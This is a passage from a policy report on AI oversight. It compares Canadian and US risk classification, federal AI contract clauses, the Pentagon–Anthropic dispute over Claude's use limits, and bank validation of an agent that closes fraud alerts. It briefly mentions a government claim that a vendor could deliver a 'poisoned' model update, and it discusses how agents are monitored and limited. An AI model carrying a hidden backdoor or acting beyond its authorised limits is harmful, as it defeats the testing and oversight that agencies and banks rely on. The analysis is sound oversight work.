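| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 28 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 29 |
| Raw impact score | 65 | 169 | 90 |

A raw score of 90 is 53% of the maximum, which puts the agent in Level III, high impact. Eighty percent of the 77 mitigation points is 61.6, so the department needs 62 points for the deduction. With 61 points, the agent stays at 53%. With 62, its score falls to 76.5, or 45%, which puts it in Level II, moderate impact. (The Secretariat implies, without quite stating it, that the score after the deduction determines the level.)

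The level determines how much scrutiny the system needs. The requirements below come from the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The government has since amended the directive, but higher levels still require stricter peer review and more human involvement.

| Level | Score | Peer review | Human involvement | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
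| I | 0–25% | None | The system may decide alone | No special approval |
| II | 26–50% | At least one expert | The system may decide alone | No special approval |
| III | 51–75% | At least one expert | A person makes the final decision | Deputy head, the department's most senior official |
| IV | 76–100% | At least two experts | A person makes the final decision | Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers |

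The experts may come from other government bodies, universities, research organizations or contractors, and the department must publish their review or a plain summary before the system goes into use. Canada requires more senior people to approve riskier systems, while OMB wants the lowest appropriate official to accept the risk. The American approach is faster and gives the decision to someone who knows the program, but the Canadian approach makes it harder for a program manager with a backlog to approve a risky system alone.

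Under these requirements, if the flood agent has 61 mitigation points, an officer must make every final decision and the deputy head must approve the system. One more point would remove both requirements, so the agent could decide grants alone. The deduction gives departments a good reason to add safeguards, but the formula counts all safeguards toward the same total. A department could therefore earn the last point by consulting one more group or improving its privacy controls, neither of which would catch a wrongly refused grant.

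The deduction also makes Level IV rare, because a system that qualifies for the deduction needs a raw score of nearly 90% of the maximum to reach that level.

Rules that cover many systems can require little of some of them. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* records a score of 30 for a tool that helps manage the employment insurance workload. That score put the tool in Level I, which required neither peer review nor notice to claimants. A résumé-screening tool with a similarly low score would face few requirements in Canada beyond the published assessment and the basic duties that apply at every level, such as testing and monitoring.

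### Do thresholds invite lower classifications?

Both governments let the department that wants a system make the first classification, and its officials have a reason to classify the system as less risky because doing so saves them work and delay. In the United States, the timing of some changes looks suspicious, because the Department of Energy and the EPA removed high-impact labels around the date when the labels began to require completed safeguards. The Department of Health and Human Services reported more uses of AI than any other agency but classified very few of them as high-impact, despite its role in public health.

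The changes may also have been corrections. The memorandum classifies uses rather than products, and Copilot is a general office assistant, so the correct label depends on what staff at Oak Ridge do with it. The original label was probably wrong if they use it to draft emails, but removing it was a mistake if they use it to evaluate job applicants. Not every agency chose the easiest label. Labor, which had not sorted its uses by risk before, applied the high-impact label to a tool that removes personal information. OPM wrote its memo because it thought agencies were applying the label too often.

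The overall percentages are weak evidence as well. High-impact uses made up 12% of the 2025 inventory, while the closest equivalent under the Biden administration's rules made up about 16% in 2024. But the inventory grew so much that the number of uses in the riskier category rose from roughly 340 to 430. Without NASA's research projects, the 2025 share would have been nearly 14%. The change in definition could account for the rest of the drop.

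The 110 exclusions are a better test because agencies should have written reasons for each. OMB could remove the original conclusions from a sample of those files and ask reviewers from other agencies to classify the uses again. It would also need to sample uses that agencies never presumed to be high-impact, because an official who decided at the outset that an AI tool only assisted staff may not have written down why.

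Canada's broad scope gives officials less reason to argue that a system only assists, but they still have a reason to seek a lower level. The flood agent would drop from Level III to Level II if its raw score fell by six points, even without the mitigation deduction. A department could lower the score that much by judging a few effects "moderate" rather than "high." The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for questions about mitigation, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But when the question is about risk, a department that has not investigated a danger can score lower than one that has found it.

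Publication lets outsiders challenge these judgments, provided departments complete the assessments. The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* put the number of completed assessments at only 18 in 2024, five years after the government introduced the directive. That November, the government proposed that departments approve a summary of how each system meets the directive and submit it to the Secretariat before using the system. Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) also proposed that the experts who review a system examine its impact assessment, and that departments record each time a person overrides the system. An expert examining the assessment could question a score of 84 before the system went into use. The override records could later show that a Level II system was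 making mistakes serious enough to belong in Level III.

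## Federal contract terms and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The American rules on high-impact AI bind agencies, not vendors. An official who wants an AI agent to assess flood grants must test it first and monitor it afterwards, but the vendor has to cooperate only as far as its contract requires. On April 3, 2025, OMB therefore issued M-25-22, a companion to M-25-21 on what agencies should put in their contracts. It applies to contracts that agencies put out to bid from September 30, 2025, according to the OECD's summary, *OMB AI Acquisition Guidance (M-25-22)* (2026). It excludes national security systems and AI that is only incidental to a purchase.

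### What M-25-22 puts in a contract

Contracts must provide for performance monitoring and regular risk assessments. Contracts for high-impact AI must also cover the minimum practices, including testing before deployment. The flood agency would need a clause letting it test the agent on old applications before deployment and on new ones afterward.

The memorandum also bars a vendor from using non-public government data to train public AI models, so the vendor could not improve its commercial product with applicants' photographs and property records. The contract must also specify who owns the data and any intellectual property.

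Agencies must also avoid depending on one vendor. If the flood agency cannot export its case files in a format another vendor's software can read, it may keep an unreliable agent because switching would cost too much.

To make an acceptance criterion enforceable, the agency still has to specify in the contract the permitted error rate (say, one wrong refusal in 1,000), which cases count, who judges the answers and what happens if the agent fails.

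### Autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon has its own rule for autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023 with the requirements described here. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A missile that homes in on a ship chosen by a person is only semi-autonomous.

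Autonomous weapons generally need senior approval before formal development and again before the military fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both steps. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must also approve fielding.

Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that defend crewed bases, ships and vehicles against sudden attacks, such as a salvo of missiles, as long as they target objects rather than people. Supervised systems that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles are exempt on the same condition. Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, for example by jamming a drone's radio, are also exempt.

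Before development, the reviewers must find that the design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The weapon must keep to the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for instructions. The design must minimize failures that could lead to an unintended attack, and the reviewers must see a plan for realistic tests that allow for an enemy's countermeasures. Before fielding, they need evidence from those tests and must find that operators have adequate training and procedures. Lawyers review the weapon at both stages. If there is an urgent military need, the deputy secretary can waive any of these requirements except the legal review.

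The directive neither requires a person to approve each shot nor sets a maximum failure rate. It is also an internal policy, so the department can rewrite it, and a company that sells the department an AI model has no right to enforce it. A vendor that wants a lasting limit on how the military uses its model has to put the limit in the contract.

### How the dispute with Anthropic began

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic let the military use Claude for some purposes it denied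 to ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations, but its terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

The vendor rather than the buyer set these operating limits, and no software enforced them. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the military had installed it.

In fall 2025, the two sides began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to include similar wording in all its AI contracts.

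Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the new terms. Otherwise the department would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or it might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the limits. Judge Lin later noted that these threats were inconsistent, because the second would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security.

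Amodei refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designation followed on March 3. On March 4, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, sent him new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

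### What each side argued

Anthropic gave different reasons for its two limits. It believed that Claude was not yet reliable enough to conduct lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause. Amodei told Michael that Anthropic had based its proposals on knowledge of how the models behave and fail, and was not questioning the military's expertise. Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

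Better evidence could settle much of the argument about weapons. If a weapon that used Claude passed the realistic tests that Directive 3000.09 requires, Anthropic's case for the prohibition would be weaker. Tests could also measure how often Claude collects too much information, but they could not settle the political question of whether the law permits too much surveillance. Anthropic said that giving up the limits would contradict its values, so good test results might not have changed its position on weapons or surveillance.

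The Pentagon's main argument was about who controls military operations, and Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over them. In a memo of March 2, Michael wrote that the company had insisted on terms stricter than the law, claimed an approval role in operations, become hostile in the press and questioned a use of Claude that its contract allowed. Michael later said the claim about an approval role referred to a meeting on December 4, where Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Before the designation, Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to the use of Claude that Michael said it had questioned.

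In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends the department's position for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative research organization. He argues that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a critical system. This is a reasonable concern even if the vendor acts in good faith. For example, if Claude helped run a ship's defenses and the crew wanted to let the system fire on approaching drones without human approval, the navy and Anthropic could honestly disagree about whether this is lethal autonomous warfare. Discovering that disagreement during an attack could endanger the ship.

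That concern is a good reason to choose another vendor or to define the prohibited uses more precisely. It doesn't by itself show that Anthropic would sabotage a military system. The two courts that considered the designation disagreed about whether the government had enough evidence to impose it.

### Two designations and two rulings

The department had designated Anthropic under two laws, which different courts review. Anthropic (2026) distinguishes them in its appeal brief.

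| | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on supply chain risks to national security systems | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law on supply chain security in federal purchasing |
| Early ruling | Blocked the designation on March 26 | Refused on April 8 to suspend the designation |
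| Final ruling | Against the government, August 27 | For the government, 2–1, September 25 |
| Result | Permanent block on the designation and the wider boycott | Designation stands while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

The law in the California case defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The government first argued that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation. When it became clear that the company had no such access, the government shifted to arguing that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" update. Judge Lin replied that the department and its cloud providers test each new model before use, and that the government had not explained in its record why those tests were insufficient. A test could miss a carefully hidden fault, but the government conceded that this risk was no greater for Claude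 than for any other "black box" model.

The government's remaining reason was distrust, based largely on Anthropic's public criticism and its questions about how the military used Claude. Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for its speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found that the department had broken its own procedures. Its regulations require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael wrote the assessment while he was negotiating the contract. The department also left no evidence that it had considered less intrusive measures, which the law requires it to do.

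*The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that Lin left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude and choose another provider. Lin objected to the department using a contract dispute to cut Anthropic off from other agencies and from unrelated business with military contractors.

The D.C. Circuit gave the department's judgment more weight. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing the financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a summary from a database of court cases. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that in September two of the three judges held that the department had "ample support" for finding that the continued use of Claude in its systems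 posed a national security risk. They saw balancing the risks of new technology as part of the secretary's job. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In its petition, the company argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that the department skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse predicted that it would probably rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings favoring the executive branch.

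Meanwhile, the department has been replacing Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that officials expected to finish moving their classified work off Claude within weeks. Even on a fast track, the move would have taken about seven months from the designation. A buyer that depends on one model may need most of a year to stop using it, even if it has every right to do so.

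The dispute also shows that one vendor's limits can achieve little alone. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. If those vendors accept "all lawful uses," the military can do with their models what Anthropic would not allow with Claude, subject to the law and the department's own directives.

### The first draft of the GSA clause

On March 6, a week after Trump's order, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, published a draft contract clause with a similar demand. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given the government an irrevocable license to use a vendor's AI for any lawful government purpose during the contract. It would have barred the AI from refusing requests on the basis of the vendor's discretionary policies,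 but would not have required the vendor to retrain its model. The clause would also have overridden any conflicting vendor terms. Under it, Anthropic could not have enforced its two prohibitions if the government's use was lawful.

The draft also banned AI systems with foreign components and required vendors to follow "unbiased AI principles," which included avoiding "ideological dogmas." If an agency ended a contract because the vendor violated those principles, the vendor would have to pay reasonable decommissioning costs, with no cap.

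### What industry objected to

GSA published a revised draft on June 17. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares it with the March version. The revised clause's title referred to large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind Claude and ChatGPT, instead of AI systems in general. The Professional Services Council, a contractors' association, welcomed a narrower license for the government and a risk-based foreign-ownership check (PSC, 2026). Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that the revision also protected trade secrets and capped decommissioning costs.

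Many contractors still objected, because most of them build on another company's model. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) notes that the June draft's duties extended through the whole supply chain, including to developers that had no contract with the government. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of government suppliers, argued in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause* (2026) that contractors using another company's model cannot guarantee the model's neutrality, stop its developer's staff from reviewing content, or make the developer disclose the model's intermediate steps. A small firm that rents a model has little power to change the developer's standard terms.

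The suppliers also objected to the ownership rules. The government would own everything the model produced under the contract, even if the output drew on the contractor's existing material. For example, if a firm connected its library of engineering manuals to a model, the government could own answers copied largely from those manuals.

Critics also complained that the draft could apply to contracts that had little to do with AI. It exempted "incidental" uses without defining the term, so a consultant who used a chatbot to polish a report might have had to comply with the whole clause.

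### The version effective October 19

GSA issued its final text in late September as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that it can apply before completing formal rulemaking. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that contracting officers could use the clause immediately and may also add it to existing contracts.

| Subject | March draft | Version effective October 19 |
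|---|---|---|
| Scope | Contracts for AI capabilities, including AI that a contractor uses to do the work | Government purchases of AI; generally not a contractor's internal tools |
| Testing | The government may run its own automated tests at any time | The government keeps the right to run automated tests, including for bias, truthfulness and safety |
| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | At any time |
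| Notice of changes that materially weaken safeguards or performance | Within seven days of identifying the change | Within seven days |
| Other firms in the supply chain | The contractor answers for every AI provider's compliance | The contractor uses "best efforts" to vet AI subcontractors; duties pass down only to those that handle government data |
| Decommissioning costs | No cap | At most 25% of the affected order, after termination for cause |
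| Accuracy | "Unbiased AI principles" | "Reasonable efforts" to be accurate and objective and to acknowledge uncertainty |

Industry got much of what it wanted on scope, supply chains and costs. Contractors also no longer have to apply the foreign-control rules to fully open models, whose developers publish the code and training data as well as the weights. The exemption does not cover models whose developers publish only the weights. The contractor is still responsible for carrying out the clause and must use "best efforts" to vet subcontractors, which may be a stricter duty than the "due diligence" in the June draft.

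The government now has more power to suspend a system. An agency that notices the flood agent refusing twice as many applications as usual can stop it without first proving a fault. But the seven-day notice may arrive too late to prevent harm. If the agent handles 200 applications a day and the vendor weakens a safeguard on Monday, the agent could process 1,400 before the vendor has to tell the agency. The March draft also called for vendors to make reasonable efforts to offer a new major version for 30 days of evaluation before withdrawing the old one. An agency that wants to test changes before they affect applicants should include such a period in its order.

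The cap leaves some of the cost of a failed system with the agency. If the flood agent's order is worth $2 million, the vendor owes at most $500,000 toward decommissioning. If removing the agent costs $800,000, the agency must pay the other $300,000, which gives it a reason to keep a mediocre system.

Critics of the earlier drafts were relieved but still cautious. In *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026), Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the final text a significant improvement. The government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content." Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, did not know exactly what that meant and worried that officials could use it to reject vendors whose content they disliked. The government's right to suspend use at any time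 makes this easier, because an agency doesn't need to show that a model failed any test. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, said that parts of the clause could still discourage technology companies from selling to the government.

### What the clause leaves out about agents

GSA's March draft required vendors to give the government a way to oversee a system, intervene in it and trace what it did. A system with agentic processes also had to summarize its steps and decision points in a record that the government could read. That record would help the flood agency find out why an agent refused a grant. But the draft did not specify which steps needed a person's approval first. The June draft included any "action produced by the LLM" in the outputs that the government owns, which settles who owns the record of a payment but not whether the agent may make the payment.

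The final terms that Will describes govern data, accuracy, and the origin of models, but they don't limit what an agent may do without human approval. Two agencies could buy the same flood agent under the same clause, and one could allow it only to recommend grants while the other allowed it to pay up to $50,000 by itself.

The right to test has a similar gap. It covers automated assessments of the LLM, which would not show whether the agent's payment tool has a cap. The agency therefore has to write the agent's operating limits into its own order and secure the right to test the whole system in a sandbox, including whether the payment tool rejects a grant above the limit.

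## Banks and the independent checking of models

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, what an investment is worth and how much capital to hold, so they have long employed people to check models that others built. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on credit scoring models in 1997 and on model validation in 2000. In 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve published the much broader *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. By the time regulators replaced it in April 2026, it had led banks to invest heavily in validation, documentation and dedicated staff, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

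SR 11-7 centered on "effective challenge," in which informed, objective people look for a model's weaknesses and can get them fixed. They need a reason to look hard, the skill to understand the model and enough influence to change it. The Federal Reserve and OCC therefore wanted most validation done by staff who neither built nor used the model and had no stake in the result. A model's users are poor substitutes because they seldom question results that favor them. For example, a loan manager with a sales target has little reason to complain about a model that approves too many people.

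These validators still work for a bank that profits from its models, so they are less independent than an outsider. The regulators suggested tying validators' pay to the quality of their reviews, and they wanted internal auditors to check that validators were actually challenging the models. They also wanted a bank's control staff to have the authority to restrict a model's use, an authority that reviewers of high-impact AI in American federal agencies lack.

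### Validating a credit model

Suppose a bank builds a model that estimates the chance that an applicant for a personal loan will default within a year. The bank records the model in an inventory, along with its purpose, its inputs, any restrictions on its use, the people responsible for it and the date of its next validation. The bank then decides how closely to examine the model, usually by assigning it to a risk tier. A model used to decide on $400 million of loans a year would go in the top tier, while one that forecasts visits to a branch might get a brief check.

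The validators start with the model's design, or "conceptual soundness." They ask why the builders chose each variable and whether the borrowers in the data resemble the people who will apply. They also change the inputs slightly. If an extra $10 of monthly income moves an applicant's estimated risk from 9% to 2%, the model is unstable. They may run a second model, perhaps from a vendor, on the same applicants and investigate where the two disagree.

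Next, validators compare the model's predictions with outcomes. If the model gave 5,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default, the bank should expect about 100 defaults. If that prediction is right and defaults are independent, the number would fall between about 80 and 120 in 95% of cases. If 130 borrowers default, the validators have to find out whether the model omits something important, whether it contains an error, or whether the excess is due to chance. Defaults may also cluster, for example when a factory closes and many of its workers cannot repay their loans.

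This comparison covers only the people who got loans. The bank never sees whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it can't identify wrongful refusals from its own records. Credit bureau data can partly fill the gap by showing how refused applicants repaid other lenders.

The validators can then limit how the bank uses the model. If the data include few self-employed people, for example, the validators might require a loan officer to decide applications from that group. Under SR 11-7, a bank was expected to forbid or tightly restrict the use of a model with significant faults until someone fixed them, and to reject the model if nobody could. The bank was also expected to review each model at least once a year and to validate material changes before they took effect.

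Between reviews, the bank was supposed to track overrides, which are cases where staff reject the model's answer. If loan officers often overrule the model and turn out to be right, the model probably needs rebuilding.

### Validating an agent that closes fraud alerts

Suppose the same bank has software that flags 2,000 payments a day as suspicious, of which 100 are fraudulent. Investigators check all 2,000. The bank wants an AI agent to look into each alert, close the obvious false alarms and pass the rest to an investigator. The agent can search the customer's history, check which device made the payment and text the customer a question. It would close about 1,600 alerts a day.

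SR 11-7 might not have covered this agent. The guidance defined a model as a method that turns data into "quantitative estimates," and closing an alert is an action. The regulators wanted a "rigorous control process" for approaches outside the definition but did not describe one. A bank that tried to apply the usual steps anyway would run into several problems.

The first concerns the design. A validator can question every variable in a credit model, but not each of the billions of weights in the agent's language model, and the vendor may not disclose the model's training data. The agent also chooses its own steps. It might close one alert because the customer confirmed the payment by text, but in a similar case first check whether someone had changed the customer's phone number that morning, and find that a fraudster had. The validators can't list every route the agent might take, but they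 can require certain steps. For example, they can have the software block the agent from closing an alert until it has checked for recent changes to the customer's contact details.

Replaying old cases is also harder with the agent. A credit model's inputs are fixed before it runs, so the bank can test it on last year's applications and see what it would have predicted. The agent's inputs depend partly on its own actions. If it texts a customer about a payment from last March during a replay, nobody knows what the customer would have answered.

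The bank can test the agent on new alerts instead, but accuracy is a misleading measure because fraud is rare. An agent that closed every alert would be right 95% of the time. The validators need to know how many of the closed alerts were fraudulent, so they might have investigators reopen 300 at random. If all 300 were false alarms, the rule for clean pilots gives an upper bound of 3/300, or 1%, on the share of closed alerts that were fraudulent. On 1,600 closed alerts a day, that could still mean 16 missed frauds, or 16% of the fraud the software flagged. To lower the bound to one missed fraud a day, investigators would have to reopen 4,800 alerts and find no fraud, which would take 1,200 hours at 15 minutes each.

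Customers will eventually report many of the frauds the agent misses, which gives the bank a late check on the agent's work. This check doesn't work for money laundering alerts, because a customer who is laundering money won't complain that the bank closed the alert.

Autonomy also removes the evidence that overrides provide. While the agent only recommends, investigators can overrule it, and the bank can count how often they were right. Once the agent closes alerts by itself, the bank no longer gets this evidence free and has to pay for second opinions on a regular sample of alerts.

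Vendor changes cause the most trouble for periodic revalidation. A bank decides when to change a credit model it built, but a vendor may replace the model behind an agent on its own schedule. If validation takes six weeks and the vendor moves the bank to a new version every three months, the agent runs unvalidated for nearly half the year. The bank needs a contract that lets it keep the old version until it has validated the new one.

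SR 11-7 suggests running the old and new versions side by side, which would make that test less work. The bank could give both versions the same 6,000 alerts, limited to those the versions can resolve from existing records. If the two versions disagree on 240, investigators can study those to learn whether the new version is worse. The bank should also run the old version twice, because some of the disagreements may be ordinary variation between runs. The comparison would not reveal frauds that both versions miss.

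Of the controls banks use for models, limits on use are the best suited to AI agents. The bank could let the agent close alerts only on card payments below $500 and enforce that limit in the alert system. The Federal Reserve and OCC also expected banks to validate their own use of a vendor's product, obtain the vendor's test results and plan for losing the product. A large bank can insist on test results more easily than a small city can.

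### What American regulators replaced in 2026

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps effective challenge and still requires challengers to have expertise, independence and standing. It drops the annual review and lets the timing of validation vary with the model. Banks may use a model before validating it if the need is urgent and they apply extra controls. The regulators expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

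The new guidance also has less force than the old. The regulators wrote that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism," although they may still act against unsafe or unsound practices resulting from poor model management. Orrick explains that banks and the OCC thought people were applying the old guidance more rigidly than intended, especially at community banks.

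In a footnote, the regulators exclude generative and agentic AI models from the new guidance because such models "are novel and rapidly evolving." They leave each bank to choose suitable controls for these models through its own risk management. The guidance still covers other kinds of AI that meet the definition of a model.

At the bank with the fraud agent, SR 26-2 therefore covers the statistical software that flags a payment but not the agent that decides whether an investigator sees the flag, even though a fraud missed by either one costs the same.

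In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, the OCC promised that the agencies would soon ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including agents. In July, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned. CRA also found that countries' approaches to the risks of models and AI were increasingly diverging.

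Commentators disagree about what the exclusion means. An opinion article in American Banker, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that the technology is changing too fast for a fixed framework and that banks still have to govern it. It also credits the new guidance with recognizing the risk of not using models, which the old guidance neglected. Another American Banker article, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, objects that bankers must now answer the hard questions about agents on their own. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies. In October, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap recent limits on criticizing banks, warning that the limits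 could obstruct oversight of AI risks (Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*).

The case for flexibility is strongest for validation methods. A required annual validation would be too infrequent for an agent whose model changes every three months and too demanding for one that only drafts internal notes. But the regulators could have asked for evidence without prescribing how to gather it. They can still act against a bank for unsafe practices if its fraud agent fails badly, even if the bank did not know beforehand how much testing would be enough. This uncertainty may lead cautious banks to refuse useful agents and bolder ones to test too little.

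### What examiners may now ask about agents

The OCC partly filled the gap on November 4 with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its bank examiners. The OCC uses "super intelligence" to mean ordinary AI, a name it adopted after an executive order. The OCC (2026) considers the framework most applicable to generative AI and agents, which SR 26-2 leaves out.

Examiners are to give more weight to what happens if a system fails, how much authority the bank has given it and how closely people oversee it than to its technical sophistication. The OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts. Such an agent would probably fall outside SR 26-2 even without the footnote, because the guidance also excludes simple rule-based software. Systems whose failure would do more harm may need tighter limits on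 autonomy and more independent validation.

Before deploying an agent and after a material change to it, a bank may record the agent's purpose, the data and systems it can reach, the actions it can take and when someone must review or suspend it. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) adds that a bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its checks to models that change continuously or give varying answers. This addresses vendor updates but leaves the bank to decide how many new tests each one needs.

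The framework distinguishes human approval from monitoring by someone with the practical ability to step in. If the fraud agent closes 1,600 alerts in an eight-hour day, one monitor would have 18 seconds for each. That is hardly enough time to step in on individual cases, though the monitor might notice a sudden jump in closures. Morrison Foerster stresses that the framework sets no new expectations or enforceable standards for banks.

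The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body, oversees brokerage firms. In the *GenAI* chapter of its 2026 oversight report, FINRA warned about agents that act "without human validation and approval" or exceed the authority their users meant to give them, and said that a long chain of steps can be hard to audit. It suggested that firms monitor what agents can access, decide where a person should be involved, track agents' actions and restrict what they can do. For generative AI in general, it suggested that firms record which model version they used and when, which would help them find the decisions affected by a bad update. FINRA scrutinized agents again in its report for 2027, according to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026).

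State regulators, who supervise about 79% of American banks, have also prepared their examiners to inspect AI. In September, their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers for these inspections (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

| Document | Whom it concerns | Does it cover agents? | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 (April 2026) | Mostly banks with over $30 billion in assets | No | No criticism for non-compliance alone |
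| OCC framework (November 2026) | OCC examiners and the banks they supervise | Yes | No new requirements for banks |
| FINRA's 2026 report | Brokerage firms | Yes | Suggestions, but FINRA's existing rules still bind firms |
| State playbook (September 2026) | State bank examiners | It covers AI in general | Examiners may use it |

FINRA has a firmer basis for action than the table might suggest, because its Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a reasonably designed system of supervision, and its rules apply regardless of the technology. If an agent placed trades that no customer had authorized, FINRA would not need a special rule on agents to ask how the firm had supervised it.

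### How far financial firms have gone

Firms still seem to use generative AI mostly for tasks that are easy to check. In its survey of member firms, FINRA found that the most common use was summarizing documents and extracting information from them. Agents are at an earlier stage. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, which draws on FINRA staff's conversations with numerous firms, FINRA executive Greg Ruppert describes agents as moving from discussion into early practical use.

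Those firms are beginning to explore agents that handle routine fraud work, monitor alerts about market manipulation and money laundering, write software and execute trades. Ruppert does not say how many firms are doing so or identify any agent that a firm approved or refused. Many of the descriptions could fit agents with different degrees of human oversight, so a "fraud detection agent" may close alerts alone at one firm and only sort them at another.

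Supervisors are collecting better information. By June, American regulators had begun asking about AI in routine examinations, according to a Reuters report summarized in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) described a wider effort to contain AI risks, citing six people familiar with the matter. Regulators in the United States and Europe were also looking at whether banks could recover from a serious disruption (Ofonagoro, *Banks Are Embracing AI*, 2026). But examiners' findings about individual banks are normally confidential, so one bank can't easily learn from another's failed validation.

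Under SR 11-7, one way to judge whether validators had real influence was to look for cases in which a bank changed a model, or its use of one, because of their work. Banks could apply the same test to agents by counting how many their validators rejected, restricted or sent back. If validators reviewed 40 agents and changed nothing, the bank should find out whether they were free to object.

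## Medicine: autonomous diagnosis and prescription renewal

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a medical device off the American market until it has seen evidence that the device works. It is independent of the device's maker, whereas a bank's validators work for the firm that wants to use the model. In April 2018, the FDA authorized IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic eye disease. It was the first medical device to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the images. In January 2026, Utah launched a program meant to let an AI system renew prescriptions without a doctor's prior consent. The FDA required a finished trial before IDx-DR could be sold, while Utah is collecting most of its evidence from patients who already use the system.

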